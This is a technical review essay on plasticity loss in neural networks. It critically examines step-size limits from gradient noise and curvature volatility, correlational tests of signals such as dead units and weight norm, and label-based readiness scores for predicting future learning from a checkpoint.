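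Parameters with tiny gradients dominate the average. The weights of a dead unit are an extreme case. Their √v̂ shrinks towards zero, so η/√v̂ can grow to 100,000 at Adam's default settings. Weight decay limits this growth by giving these weights a small gradient. Baveja and colleagues find that the effective step size drifts upward from task to task even with weight decay, and they attribute this to growing weights. An increase in dead units could produce the same drift even if the weights that still learn take no larger steps.

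### The limit from fluctuating curvature

Gradient noise is only one of the two ways in which Baveja and colleagues think trainability can fail. In the other, curvature disappears or fluctuates so much that steps of the same size sometimes lower the loss and sometimes overshoot. To detect fluctuations, they track the sharpness, rescaled for Adam with the shortcut described earlier,

λ̄ = λ₁ · η / RMS(√v̂)

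and compute its volatility, the squared deviation of λ̄ from its running mean μ, divided by that mean:

Vol = (λ̄ − μ)² / μ

The limit on the step size is then 1/(κ·Vol), where κ is a constant.

A loss with one parameter shows why fluctuations matter. If the curvature λ varies at random from step to step, with mean m and variance s², each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance from the minimum on average by

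E[(1 − ηλ)²] = 1 − 2ηm + η²(m² + s²)

This is below 1 only if η < 2m/(m² + s²). When the curvature is steady, the limit is the usual 2/m. When the fluctuations are much larger than the mean, the limit is about 2 divided by the volatility, s²/m.

Suppose the curvature is 10 on 99 steps out of 100 and 1,010 on the remaining one. The mean curvature of 20 would alone allow steps of up to 0.1, but the formula gives a limit of about 0.004. At η = 0.01, most steps shrink the distance by 10%, and one in a hundred multiplies it by about nine. The limit is cautious, because a typical run would still converge at this step size, with 99 good steps outweighing each bad one. However, rare runs with several bad steps close together would drive up the average squared distance.

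Baveja and colleagues reach the same formula by averaging log|1 − ηλ| and requiring the quadratic part to stay small next to the linear part. That argument doesn't work as a stability condition. As long as ηλ stays between 0 and 1, more fluctuation makes the average logarithm more negative, so by this measure it speeds up convergence. Averaging the squared distance, as above, justifies the formula instead. They also offer a limit that keeps the probability of an unstable step below a chosen δ, using Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount:

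η ≤ 2 / (m + s√((1 − δ)/δ))

With δ = 0.05, this also gives about 0.004 in the example.

A more serious problem is that they count the step size twice. The rescaled sharpness λ̄ already contains it, so without momentum, the stability condition for steady curvature is simply λ̄ < 2. The appendix multiplies λ̄ by the effective step size again before comparing it with 2. Counting the step size once turns the condition for fluctuating curvature into

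μ + s̄²/μ < 2

where μ and s̄² are the mean and variance of λ̄. In words, the mean plus the volatility must stay below 2, and no constant κ is necessary. Adam's momentum raises the limit for steady curvature from 2 to 38, but the paper doesn't work out its effect when curvature fluctuates.

The paper also defines the volatility inconsistently. The main text uses only the newest reading's squared deviation from the running mean, which is close to zero whenever that reading falls near the mean, even when the readings vary widely. The theory appendix uses a running average of squared deviations, which avoids this problem. The printed formula for the running mean is also wrong. With the suggested decay of 0.9, its first value would be nine times the first reading. If each reading uses a different mini-batch, the volatility includes differences between batches and errors in estimating λ₁, as well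 as real changes in the loss surface.

The main evidence for volatility as a warning sign is that it rose before accuracy fell. This was seen over the first 20 tasks in networks trained with weight decay, at three learning rates. The ranges below come from the plots in the first version of the paper by Baveja and colleagues.

| Learning rate | Volatility | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
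| 0.0001 | about 0.1 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 0.001 | about 0.3 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

The network with a learning rate of 0.0001 had roughly ten times the volatility of the one at 0.00001 and learned much better. The slower network may have needed more time, and volatility rises with the learning rate partly because λ̄ contains the learning rate. Still, the level of volatility doesn't rank these networks correctly, a fault the paper also finds in the other indicators. A rise within a single run is more informative than a comparison between networks.

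### One limit per layer

Baveja and colleagues combine noise and volatility by adding the volatility to the noise. For each layer, the combined limit is

α̃ = B‖ĝ‖² / (σ² + ‖ĝ‖²·Vol)

A weight between 0 and 1, which they set to 1, can reduce the volatility term. Because the formula uses the mini-batch gradient ĝ, the limit is too high when noise dominates. Dividing through makes the effect of each part easier to see:

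1/α̃ = σ²/(B‖ĝ‖²) + Vol/B

The formula divides the volatility by the batch size. With a batch size of 256, a noise-critical step size of 1 and a volatility of 1, the combined limit is 0.996, and the volatility would have to reach 256 to bring the limit down to 0.5. If each layer's volatility were in the range of the table above, the combined limit and the noise limit would be almost the same. Yet the paper reports that the combined limit predicts accuracy best, so either the volatilities in individual layers were far larger or the code differs from the printed formula.

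*Curvature-Weighted Gradient Diversity* (2026) divides the noise in each direction by the curvature there, adds up the results, and recommends smaller steps when the total is high. Noise in sharply curved directions therefore counts less, whereas it counts more in the fuller formula of McCandlish and colleagues. The 2026 formula concerns how close training can get to the minimum, while theirs concerns how much the next step achieves. The 2026 analysis assumes a bowl-shaped loss. If the noise is equal in all directions and the most curved direction has 50 times the curvature of the flattest, its noise measure is 3.9 times smaller than the one in the standard bound.

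### The scheduler

The scheduler of Baveja and colleagues checks every layer every 40 steps. If a layer's effective step size exceeds both 0.12 and 0.8 times its combined limit, the scheduler multiplies that layer's learning rate by 0.99. During the first 30% of training, it multiplies the rate by 1.01 if the effective step size is far below the limit. Halving a learning rate takes 69 consecutive reductions, or 2,760 steps, which is about 34 epochs in this set-up.

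They tested the scheduler on three networks, and also trained each one without it and with a reset at every task. The first network uses concatenated ReLU (CReLU), an activation function that outputs both the positive and the negative part of the weighted sum, so every unit has a path for the gradient. The second uses weight decay, and the third uses the Wasserstein regulariser. Without the scheduler, the CReLU network stayed near chance (0.1) and the weight-decay network fell to it. With the scheduler, both reached about 0.5. The Wasserstein network declined mildly without the scheduler and reached about 0.65 with it.

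These gains show that the original step sizes were too large, but they are weaker evidence about loss of trainability. The CReLU network did badly from the start, so it had no trainability to lose. Baveja and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of a regulariser, which would have kept the effective step size down. For the weight-decay network, the table above suggests a simpler remedy, which is to lower the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate and without a scheduler, its accuracy was 0.50 to 0.62 over the first 20 tasks, at least as good as the scheduled network's 0.5. The comparison does not include a lower constant rate or a hand-set decay.

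Baveja and colleagues point out that the scheduled learning rates decline much like the schedules that engineers design by hand. Under weight decay the rate dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off, and with the Wasserstein regulariser it rose briefly before falling within each task. But the scheduler's rules make a decline likely, because after the first 30% of training it can only lower the rate. Baveja and colleagues describe the method as needing no tuning, though it has several fixed constants, and they don't explain the value of 0.12.

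In an ablation, they found that only the joint limit consistently restored trainability. They also tested task lengths of 100, 250 and 500 epochs and reported that the scheduler maintained trainability on longer tasks.

Most violations of the step-size limit were in the first layer, and giving each layer its own learning rate led to clearly higher accuracy than using one rate for the whole network. The first layer has 200,960 parameters, at least three quarters of the network's total, so any average over the whole network mostly describes that layer. This may be why the whole-network result followed the first layer closely. The layer's size doesn't explain why it exceeded its limit, and the experiments don't show whether the same would happen in a deeper network.

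### Counting violations to predict accuracy

To test the combined limit as a predictor, Baveja and colleagues count the fraction of steps on which at least one layer exceeds its limit. They rescale this fraction to the range of the measured accuracy curve and plot the two together. The plots cover 20 tasks for the three networks above and five tasks for a plain ReLU network.

The rescaling removes most of the ways the prediction could be wrong. A network that exceeds its limit on 5% of steps and another that exceeds it on 60% could both end up with a predicted accuracy of 0.2. After rescaling, only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and accuracy that drifts steadily downward over 20 tasks will match any other steadily changing quantity. The paper compares the curves by eye and reports no error or correlation. A stronger test would fix the conversion from violations to accuracy on some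 runs and apply it unchanged to others. It would also use the violations in one task to predict accuracy in the next, because a count over the same task can track the decline but not predict it.

### Explaining the earlier indicators

Baveja and colleagues use their two limits to explain why the other indicators sometimes work. Growing weights tend to raise sharpness and its fluctuations, which lowers the curvature limit. A shrinking gradient lowers the noise limit if the variance between examples stays high. A network with a high Hessian rank can therefore fail to learn if its steps exceed either limit, and one with a low rank can keep learning if its steps stay within both.

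They also propose a condition under which a falling rank is harmful. As curvature concentrates in fewer directions, the part of the gradient in those directions may not grow to match. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the remaining curved directions, they estimate that the noise limit for those directions is cos²θ times the original limit. For example, a limit of 0.4 would fall to 0.1 if only a quarter of the gradient's squared length lay in those directions.

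The justification for the estimate assumes that noise is equal in all directions, but that assumption gives a different result. Keeping only r of the d directions would also reduce the noise to a fraction r/d of its original value, so the limit would be (d/r)·cos²θ times the original limit, which is usually a large increase. The estimate holds only if nearly all the noise lies in the curved directions.

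Gradient noise may well be concentrated in the high-curvature directions. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds that the noise variance in a direction grows roughly as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. A direction with 100 times the curvature would then have between 100 and 10,000 times the noise variance. This supports the conclusion of Baveja and colleagues, though not their reason for it. Noise and curvature therefore aren't independent signals, since whatever raises the sharpness tends to raise the noise too.

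### What a replication on larger networks would need

Nobody appears to have published a replication or the code for these experiments, although Wang and colleagues cite the paper in their work on predicting plasticity. A replication would first have to settle some details, such as the number of training steps. Training for 250 epochs on 21,000 images in batches of 256 takes about 20,500 steps, but the plots in the paper's first version show about 11,700 steps per task for the weight-decay network.

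The compute needed for the sharpness estimate is also unclear, because the main text and the appendix of Baveja and colleagues describe the estimate differently. The main text describes one Hessian-vector product at every step as a "negligible overhead", but it would add two to three gradients' worth of compute per step. The pseudocode computes an estimate for each layer every 40 steps. With the appendix's 100 products per estimate, that would add five to seven and a half gradients' worth per step for each layer. The two versions also measure volatility over different periods, because a window of 30 readings covers 30 steps in the main text's version and 1,200 in the pseudocode's.

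Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, track the top eigenvalue of Adam's rescaled Hessian in transformers with billions of parameters, using fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step. They start power iteration from the previous step's eigenvector, because a random start in networks this large would be almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector and would need many more products. They prove that the eigenvector turns only slightly between steps if the parameters move little, the Hessian changes smoothly and the top two eigenvalues are well separated.

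The proof doesn't cover sudden label changes, so a replication should run extra iterations after each one. It could also measure the top eigenvalue less often, since five Hessian-vector products take about ten backward passes.

Depth may also change the result. Ramasinghe and colleagues find that rescaled curvature grows with the number of layers and that its surges coincide with loss spikes, mostly while the learning rate is still rising. They reduce the instability by keeping some layers inactive at first and activating them as the learning rate falls, which controls the curvature as well as the step size. The number of steps on which at least one layer exceeds its limit would also grow with depth. If each layer exceeded its limit on 5% of steps, independently of the others, at least one layer would do so on about 10% of steps in a two-layer network and 79% in a 30-layer network.

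The limit now includes 2/β, which may not describe real networks well. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies the critical learning rate of large language models, above which the next step raises the loss. It cites experiments in which this rate reached 40/λ₁, twenty times the theoretical limit of 2/λ₁, while sharpness was falling during training. A replication could measure the critical rate directly on some checkpoints and compare it with the predicted limit.

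The same paper describes an earlier scheduler that kept the learning rate at the stability limit throughout training. It beat a constant rate but not the usual warm-up followed by decay, so the baselines should include both schedules and a constant rate tuned on the whole sequence. The tasks should also vary, because Baveja and colleagues test only abrupt label changes.

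## Do the signals track plasticity across different settings?

Baveja and colleagues tested their combined limit on small networks that memorised random MNIST labels. A signal that works in that setting may fail with another task, architecture or training algorithm. Most tests across settings come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's data and targets keep changing even when the task stays the same.

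### From moving together to causing

The weakest evidence is a correlation between a signal and plasticity in one set of experiments. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* reports that, for agents that learned a series of small arcade games, the methods with the best scores also tended to build up fewer dormant units. But a good method usually changes many properties of a network at once, and all of them will correlate with its success whether or not they contribute to it.

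The evidence that a signal tracks plasticity is stronger if their correlation has the same sign across tasks, architectures and optimisers. Finding that 30% of a new network's units are dead is informative only if more dead units have meant less plasticity in other networks too.

A signal may also change before performance does, so it can serve as a warning even if it does not cause the decline. To be useful, the warning must also be absent from runs that never fail. Weights grow in most long runs, so weight growth comes before almost every failure but also occurs in many runs that succeed.

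The strongest evidence comes from changing a signal and seeing plasticity change with it. This evidence can still mislead, because interventions usually change other things too. ReDo, for example, works best when it replaces not only dead units but also weakly active ones that may still be learning.

A signal can meet one of these standards and fail another. It can reliably predict plasticity loss without causing it, or cause it while correlating with plasticity positively in one setting and negatively in another.

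### The 128-agent test

Lyle and colleagues based their 2023 test on the sign of the correlation, reasoning that a quantity that explains plasticity loss should correlate with it in the same direction whatever else changes.

Researchers trained 128 DQN agents on versions of a game in which an agent names the class of the image it sees. The images came from MNIST or CIFAR-10. In one version the agent earned a reward for naming the true class, and in another for naming a class assigned to the image at random. A third version gave a reward only for naming class 9 correctly. In that version, a right answer led to an image of the next class and a wrong one to an image of a random class. The agents also differed in optimiser and random seed. During training, the researchers measured plasticity with their random-target probe and recorded the weight norm, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank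 of the features (the activations inside the network) and the share of inactive units.

Each statistic correlated positively with plasticity in at least one setting and negatively in another. For the weight norm and weight rank, the sign depended on the image dataset. Larger weights went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign depended on how the game gave rewards.

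The correlations were weak throughout, and in many of the games there was none. Weak correlations can change sign by chance. If 64 of the agents saw MNIST images and the true correlation in that group was 0.1, the measured correlation would have the wrong sign about one time in five. Some of the reversals may be noise, but a statistic that barely correlates with plasticity is a poor diagnostic whatever the sign of the correlation.

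The test covered only one of this report's three signals, the fraction of inactive units. It left out λ₁, although the paper favours the shape of the loss surface as an explanation, based on other experiments such as the comparison of gradient descent with a random walk. In *AltNet*, a paper on a method that alternates between two networks and resets them in turn, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) cite the test as showing that counterexamples exist for any proposed correlate of plasticity loss. The test covered only four statistics, which is too few to support that claim. Lewandowski and colleagues and Baveja and colleagues add counterexamples for Hessian rank and sharpness.

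The test also left out the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, but the Atari experiments of Lyle and colleagues give a hint about it. In Freeway, some agents reach the maximum score and others never learn. The gradients of different examples became more independent in every run that made progress, but stayed nearly parallel in the runs that never improved. If those parallel gradients also pointed in the same direction rather than opposite directions, the signal-to-noise ratio would have been higher in the agents that failed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the parallel gradients were a cause or a symptom of the failure.

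### Does a change of sign rule out a cause?

If a signal's correlation with plasticity changes sign between settings, that rules out the signal as a cause only if no other cause varies along with it. Suppose plasticity falls by 0.01 for each unit of weight norm and by 0.8 as the share of dead units rises from 0 to 100%. The table applies this rule to six made-up networks.

| Network | Weight norm | Dead units | Plasticity |
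|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, early | 10 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Leaky ReLU, middle | 20 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Leaky ReLU, late | 30 | 0% | 0.70 |
| ReLU, method A | 30 | 0% | 0.70 |
| ReLU, method B | 20 | 40% | 0.48 |
| ReLU, method C | 10 | 80% | 0.26 |

Larger weights reduce plasticity equally in all six networks. They correlate with lower plasticity among the leaky ReLU networks but with higher plasticity among the ReLU networks, and the sign differs only because the ReLU networks with small weights also have many dead units.

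Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained several architectures for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images whose random labels kept changing. In every architecture, the weights grew as plasticity fell. In networks with normalisation layers, performance declined smoothly as the weight norm rose. Without these layers, the norm rose quickly and then levelled off, because saturated units pass back no gradient, so the weights feeding into them stop growing. A badly damaged network can therefore end up with smaller weights than a healthier one.

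Weight decay strengthens this effect because it keeps shrinking the weights of units that get no gradient. *Load Balancing Neurons* compared methods on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture and weight decay, and concluded that weight size in that setting reflects how much of the network is still active. Small weights there suggest that less of the network is active.

If the relationship between a quantity and plasticity reverses from one setting to another, that quantity alone can't explain plasticity loss everywhere, and researchers can't interpret its value without knowing the setting. To find out whether it is one cause among several, they have to change it while holding the other possible causes fixed, or measure those causes too.

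### Several mechanisms at once

In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, so it can still occur through one when another is blocked. One of these mechanisms may have affected the 128-agent test. In the naming game, the correct prediction is the reward for the current answer plus the value of all later rewards. If each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, the value of later rewards approaches 100 for an agent that always answers correctly. The average target therefore rises as the agent improves.

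To isolate this effect, the researchers trained networks to predict random targets from MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target. They then gave the networks new random targets. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks learned the new targets, even though the first task stayed fixed during training. The networks seemed to store the constant along one direction in their features, which became much larger than the others. None of the four statistics in the 128-agent test directly measures the size of the targets, so they may all have been side effects of a cause that the test didn't record.

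In another mechanism, a ReLU unit's weighted sum is positive on every input, so the unit passes it on unchanged. The paper calls this a "zombie" unit. It gets a normal gradient, so a count of dead units misses it, but a network made only of such units can represent only linear functions.

Dead and zombie units both accumulate just after the labels change. At first, the network mainly lowers its confidence in its old answers. These updates tend to push a unit's pre-activation in the same direction on every input, and the steps are large because the loss has jumped. The number of dead units rises sharply, then partly falls as the network starts to fit the new labels. A count taken soon after a task change will therefore overstate the lasting damage.

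The third mechanism is weight growth, which tends to raise sharpness. In networks with normalisation layers, it can also make a step of the same size change the output less.

The paper combines two methods because each may prevent failures that the other misses. Layer normalisation keeps the units' weighted sums in a normal range, and weight decay limits the growth of the weights. With both, three kinds of image classifier tended to become more accurate from task to task over 20 tasks of 75,000 steps each. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length or using an optimiser that adapts to curvature didn't consistently do better than this combination.

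The result supports the idea that plasticity loss has several mechanisms but doesn't separate them cleanly. Layer normalisation also prevented the rise in λ₁ in an earlier experiment, so it may block more than one mechanism. It reduced but didn't eliminate the harm from shifted targets. In reinforcement learning, weight decay interfered with learning, so the Atari experiments used layer normalisation alone, which gave modest gains.

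*Stagnant Neuron* identifies another mechanism in teams of agents, in which certain units accumulate even when the agents learn a single task. It reports that remedies for dormant units, such as ReDo, don't work on these units.

Networks that lose plasticity in different ways may still end up in a similar state. Lyle and colleagues computed the dot products between the gradients of a network's outputs for 64 inputs, which gives a version of the matrix K from the section on Hessian rank that requires no labels. They compared a network trained on shifted targets with two that had memorised a series of random labels, one with ReLU units and one with leaky ReLU units. In all three, the gradients for different inputs interfered with one another more than in a fresh network, and the off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix. The evidence is a visual comparison of a few networks, but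 if the pattern is general, a signal computed from gradients should carry over between settings better than a count of dead units, which detects only one mechanism of plasticity loss.

### Weight size and dead units in gridworlds

Measuring several quantities in the same runs lets researchers test which ones still matter once the others are known. Juliani and Ash (2024) did this in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data the current version of the agent has just collected. Their agents moved around small grid mazes, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Training had ten rounds, the first with 100 mazes. Between rounds, the researchers shuffled the input, replaced the mazes or added new ones.

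One study compared methods for preserving plasticity by the change in reward from the first round to the last. When tested separately, larger weights and more dead units were each significantly associated with a worse change in reward. Gradient norm and the size of the weight updates had no significant linear relationship with the change in reward.

They then fitted two regressions on all five quantities together, one for reward on the training mazes and one for reward on unseen mazes. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real link.

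| Quantity | Training mazes: coefficient (p) | Unseen mazes: coefficient (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | −1.83 (0.004) | 1.13 (0.148) |
| Gradient length | 0.57 (0.002) | −0.06 (0.801) |
| Dead units | 0.51 (0.932) | −21.6 (0.003) |
| Size of weight updates | −35.5 (0.790) | 327.9 (0.044) |
| Entropy | 1.63 (0.083) | −1.41 (0.221) |

On the training mazes, dead units no longer had a significant link with reward, but weight size did. Gradient length became significant, although it hadn't been on its own. On the unseen mazes, the paper's text lists dead units as the only remaining predictor, but its table also shows a p-value below 0.05 for update size. With ten tests, one p-value near 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

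A shared cause would explain why dead units lost their link with reward on the training mazes. Weight growth might both kill units and lower reward, while the dead units themselves do no harm. If weight size then had a correlation of 0.7 with dead units and −0.6 with reward, dead units would have a correlation of 0.7 × −0.6 = −0.42 with reward. Among networks with equally large weights, that correlation would be zero. The count of dead units would be a usable signal in these mazes, but reviving the units wouldn't help. The count would also be a poor signal in a setting like that of *Load Balancing Neurons*, where more dormant units were associated with smaller weights.

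The regression can't establish this. It used 27 data points, and the 95% interval for dead units on the training mazes runs from −11 to 12. That range includes a substantial harmful effect and overlaps the interval for unseen mazes, which runs from −36 to −7. The points also pool three kinds of change. When mazes accumulate, even an ideal learner's training reward falls from round to round because there is more to learn, so the change in reward doesn't measure plasticity alone.

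Juliani and Ash left out two methods, layer normalisation and CReLU, because they directly affect weight size and the number of dead units. This avoids a misleading comparison, but it also removes informative cases. CReLU gives every unit a path for the gradient, yet agents that used it still lost plasticity when the inputs were shuffled. Agents with layer normalisation kept their training performance but did worse than agents with no remedy on unseen mazes with shuffled inputs. Including these cases could have weakened the link between dead units and reward.

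### Gradients that shrink and gradients that explode

More recent work in reinforcement learning links plasticity loss to gradients that change in opposite directions. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in large, fully connected models, the reward-predicting network's gradient collapsed late in training while its share of dormant units rose. Large networks with most of their connections removed largely avoided both problems, and they kept learning without the periodic resets that helped the fully connected networks.

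In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why gradients shrink in agents that store all their past experience. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the stored data. If the network has already fitted the rest, the part of the gradient that comes from new data also shrinks as 1/k. Another part of the gradient comes from the changing targets and vanishes only at the last step of an episode, where the target includes no later prediction. The proof of 1/k decay therefore covers only that step.

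Their remedy samples recent data more often, and it improved the performance of three algorithms. But it also changes the data the agent learns from, so the gain may not come from a larger gradient. If the gradient is small because the data have barely changed, the network may still be able to learn.

In PPO agents that sample each action from a normal distribution, gradients instead grow as the standard deviation s of the actions shrinks. Sharpness, as described earlier, rises as 1/s². *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under mild assumptions, the gradient norm also grows at least as fast as 1/s, while the Hessian's approximate rank falls. That rank is at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size, or about 172,000 for the paper's robot arm. This limit restricts the rank only if the network has more parameters than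 that.

The researchers checked the growth rates by resetting s to its initial value every 500 iterations while the robot arm learned to reach a target. Each reset changes s instantly but leaves the network's weights alone, so a sudden change in the signals must come from s. Between resets, the gradient's length grew slightly faster than 1/s and the sharpness grew at about 1/s², close to the predicted rates. A shrinking s can move several signals together, so correlations between them are of little use for working out which one matters.

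They then returned to the ant that walks on ground with changing friction, and trained ordinary PPO with the history of s copied from agents that used weight decay and adjusted Adam settings. It did about as well as those agents. When they instead lowered the learning rate in proportion to s², PPO no longer collapsed, but its reward stalled just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. The smaller steps removed the instability that sharpness causes but did not restore the ability to adapt.

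The paper concludes that s can fully explain why these remedies work. But its experiments measure reward and never train the network on a probe task. An agent with a larger s also tries more varied actions and collects more informative data, which would raise the reward even if the network's ability to fit new targets hadn't changed.

### When the signal improves and the agent doesn't

Lowering the dormant count doesn't always improve performance. *PRIME* compared its full method, which resets units that are silent in both activation and gradient, with a variant that ignores the gradient. The dormant share stayed at about 10% to 18% in both, but the variant's reward dropped abruptly partway through training. Untreated agents had 40% to 45% dormant units but a higher feature rank than the full method, about 9 to 10 versus 7, so they would have looked healthier judged by rank alone. The paper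 attributes their higher rank to noisy activations from dormant units.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) shows how much the number of dormant units depends on the network and the training method. With PPO, the dormant share rose over the tasks in every setting with ReLU units, but almost no units were dormant in networks trained on a simulated running robot or a set of physics puzzles. The study also trained networks with a genetic algorithm, which mutates the weights and keeps the best variants without computing a gradient. These networks kept their plasticity even though their weights grew. That fits the idea that large weights harm plasticity through gradient descent, by making the loss sharper or the updates less effective.

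Many of these studies use reward as a stand-in for plasticity. But when Bordne and Biedenkapp probed plasticity directly in simulated robots, more plastic agents scored higher on some tasks and slightly lower on another. A signal that tracks plasticity perfectly could therefore correlate positively with reward in one task and negatively in another.

Their plots compare each run's average plasticity over the whole of training with its final score, so they can't show which declined first. The researchers suggest that noise speeds up plasticity loss, which then makes learning fail. On the four-legged runner, they also found a more sudden failure. With strong noise in the observations, the standard agent's predicted rewards grew without limit. These predictions become targets in the next round of training, so the agent was in effect learning from ever larger targets, which the 2024 experiments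 of Lyle and colleagues showed to be harmful. Recording the largest predicted reward takes almost no compute, and here it revealed a failure that the fraction of dead units can't identify.

In the same study, combining remedies for separate mechanisms did not always work better than using one. Periodic resets restored plasticity, and layer normalisation mainly kept the predictions from diverging. Averaged over the three tasks, agents with both did worse than agents with resets alone at every level of observation noise, and they kept slowly losing plasticity between resets. When the noise was in the actions instead, agents with both did better than agents with resets alone.

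## Predicting future learning from a single checkpoint

Most of the evidence in the previous section compares finished runs. Someone with one saved checkpoint and a new task needs to predict how well the network will learn it. Wang and colleagues asked which signals predict the k-step gain on the new task. They prove that two common signals can fail completely, and they propose a score that uses the gradient on the new task.

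### High rank and no gradient

The two signals are the rank of the features and the rank of the empirical neural tangent kernel, the matrix K = JJᵀ from the section on Hessian rank. Both depend on the inputs and parameters but not on the labels.

The regression counterexample has four inputs, x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The network has four hidden ReLU units without biases, and its prediction is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by an output weight. All four output weights are zero. Because xᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, a unit's weighted sum on xᵢ is the unit's i-th weight.

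| Unit | Incoming weights | Output on x₁ | Output on x₂ | Output on x₃ | Output on x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, −1, −1, −1) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, ½, −1, −1) | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The targets are 0, 0, 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. The network predicts 0 everywhere, so it is right on x₁ and x₂ and wrong on x₃ and x₄, and the loss is ¼. Its gradient has two parts:

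- An output weight's gradient on one example is the error times the unit's output. On x₁ and x₂ the error is zero, and on x₃ and x₄ every unit's output is zero.
- A hidden weight's gradient contains the unit's output weight as a factor, and all the output weights are zero.

The gradient is therefore zero on every example, so no learning rate, batch size or number of steps changes the parameters, and the k-step gain is 0 for every k. With n examples, the same construction gives n − 2 units that each respond to one input, so the features and K both have rank n − 2. At n = 100, the network still can't learn the task, even though the rank is 98 out of a possible 100.

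If the targets were 1, −1, 0 and 0, the same checkpoint would fit all four in one gradient step of size 16, because units 1 and 2 respond to exactly the inputs that need a correction. The ranks don't depend on the targets, so they are the same for both tasks. This is also true of any other signal computed only from inputs and parameters, so no such signal can correctly predict the outcome on both.

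The original targets aren't hard to learn from a different starting point. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the hidden layer is wide enough, a network of the same shape with random hidden weights removes at least 90% of the loss in one step with high probability. The required width grows slightly faster than n².

A count of dead units would have revealed the problem in this checkpoint. Units 3 and 4 never fire, and in a layer wide enough for the random network to succeed, nearly all units would be dead. But if units 3 and 4 were copies of units 1 and 2, no unit would be dead and the checkpoint would still be stuck. The exact Hessian also has rank n − 2 here, even though it depends on the targets. The estimate of Hessian rank from the examples' gradients would be 0, which correctly indicates that the checkpoint is stuck.

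The counterexample works because the targets lie entirely in the directions that the features do not span. Lyle and colleagues define plasticity as an average over many learning objectives, and by that definition the rank is still a good guide. If all n targets were random, the network could remove (n − 2)/n of the loss on average, or 98% at n = 100. A high rank can therefore show that a checkpoint will learn most tasks without showing that it will learn the next one.

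### Gradients that cancel

The classification version fails in another way. It has four examples, with x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ and x₄ in the other. The network again has four hidden units, one per example. Each unit outputs ½ on its own example, ¼ on both examples of the other class, and 0 on the other example of its own class. The output weights are zero, so the network gives each class a probability of ½ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

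The error is −½ on the first class and ½ on the second. For the output weight of unit 1, x₁ contributes −½ × ½ = −¼, while x₃ and x₄ each contribute ½ × ¼ = ⅛. These contributions sum to zero, as they do for every other unit. Gradient descent on all four examples therefore never changes the weights, although no unit is dead and the features have rank 3 out of 4.

In the classification version, the gradients on individual examples are not zero, so a mini-batch of one or two examples changes the weights. The checkpoint is a saddle point, so some directions lead downhill, and noise can push the network into one of them. Wang and colleagues note that their proof doesn't establish zero gain for mini-batch training. This example therefore shows that strong gradients on individual examples don't guarantee a useful average gradient, but the network is less firmly stuck than at the regression checkpoint.

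### Optimization readiness

Since a signal without labels can't separate learnable tasks from unlearnable ones, Wang and colleagues build their score from the new task's gradient. They call it optimization readiness:

OR = S × R, where S = ‖g‖²/L

The gradient strength S is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the loss L, matching the division by initial loss in the k-step gain. R is the gradient reliability. In both counterexamples the true gradient is zero, so the score is 0. The score is also defined as 0 if the loss is zero or every mini-batch gradient is zero.

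A lower bound on the one-step gain G⁽¹⁾ motivates multiplying S by R. The proof assumes that the curvature is at most β everywhere and that mini-batch gradients equal the full gradient on average.

1. The descent inequality from the first section gives E[L(θ₁)] ≤ L − η‖g‖² + ½βη² E‖ĝ‖², where ĝ is the mini-batch gradient and θ₁ are the parameters after one step.
2. By the definition of R, E‖ĝ‖² equals ‖g‖²/R. The average decrease in loss is therefore at least η‖g‖²(1 − βη/(2R)).
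3. Dividing by L turns the decrease into a gain: G⁽¹⁾ ≥ ηS(1 − βη/(2R)).
4. Writing the step size as η = αR/β gives G⁽¹⁾ ≥ (α(1 − α/2)/β) × S × R.

The product S × R in the last line is the readiness. Wang and colleagues drop the factor of ½ from step 1, which gives the weaker constant α(1 − α)/β for α between 0 and 1. With the ½ kept, the guarantee is largest at α = 1, where it equals OR/(2β). This is the largest guaranteed decrease from the section on the signal-to-noise ratio, divided by the loss.

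### The curvature that the score leaves out

The score omits the β that appears in the bound. Two checkpoints rarely have the same curvature, so ranking them by the bound would require dividing each one's readiness by its own β.

The two-weight network from the section on λ₁ shows how much this can matter. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)², and a = b = 1 gives the same function as a = 10 and b = 0.1. Suppose ab is close but not equal to 1, so a little loss remains. There is only one example, so R = 1. From the gradient, S = 2(a² + b²), and the curvature is about a² + b².

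| Quantity | a and b near 1 | a near 10, b near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
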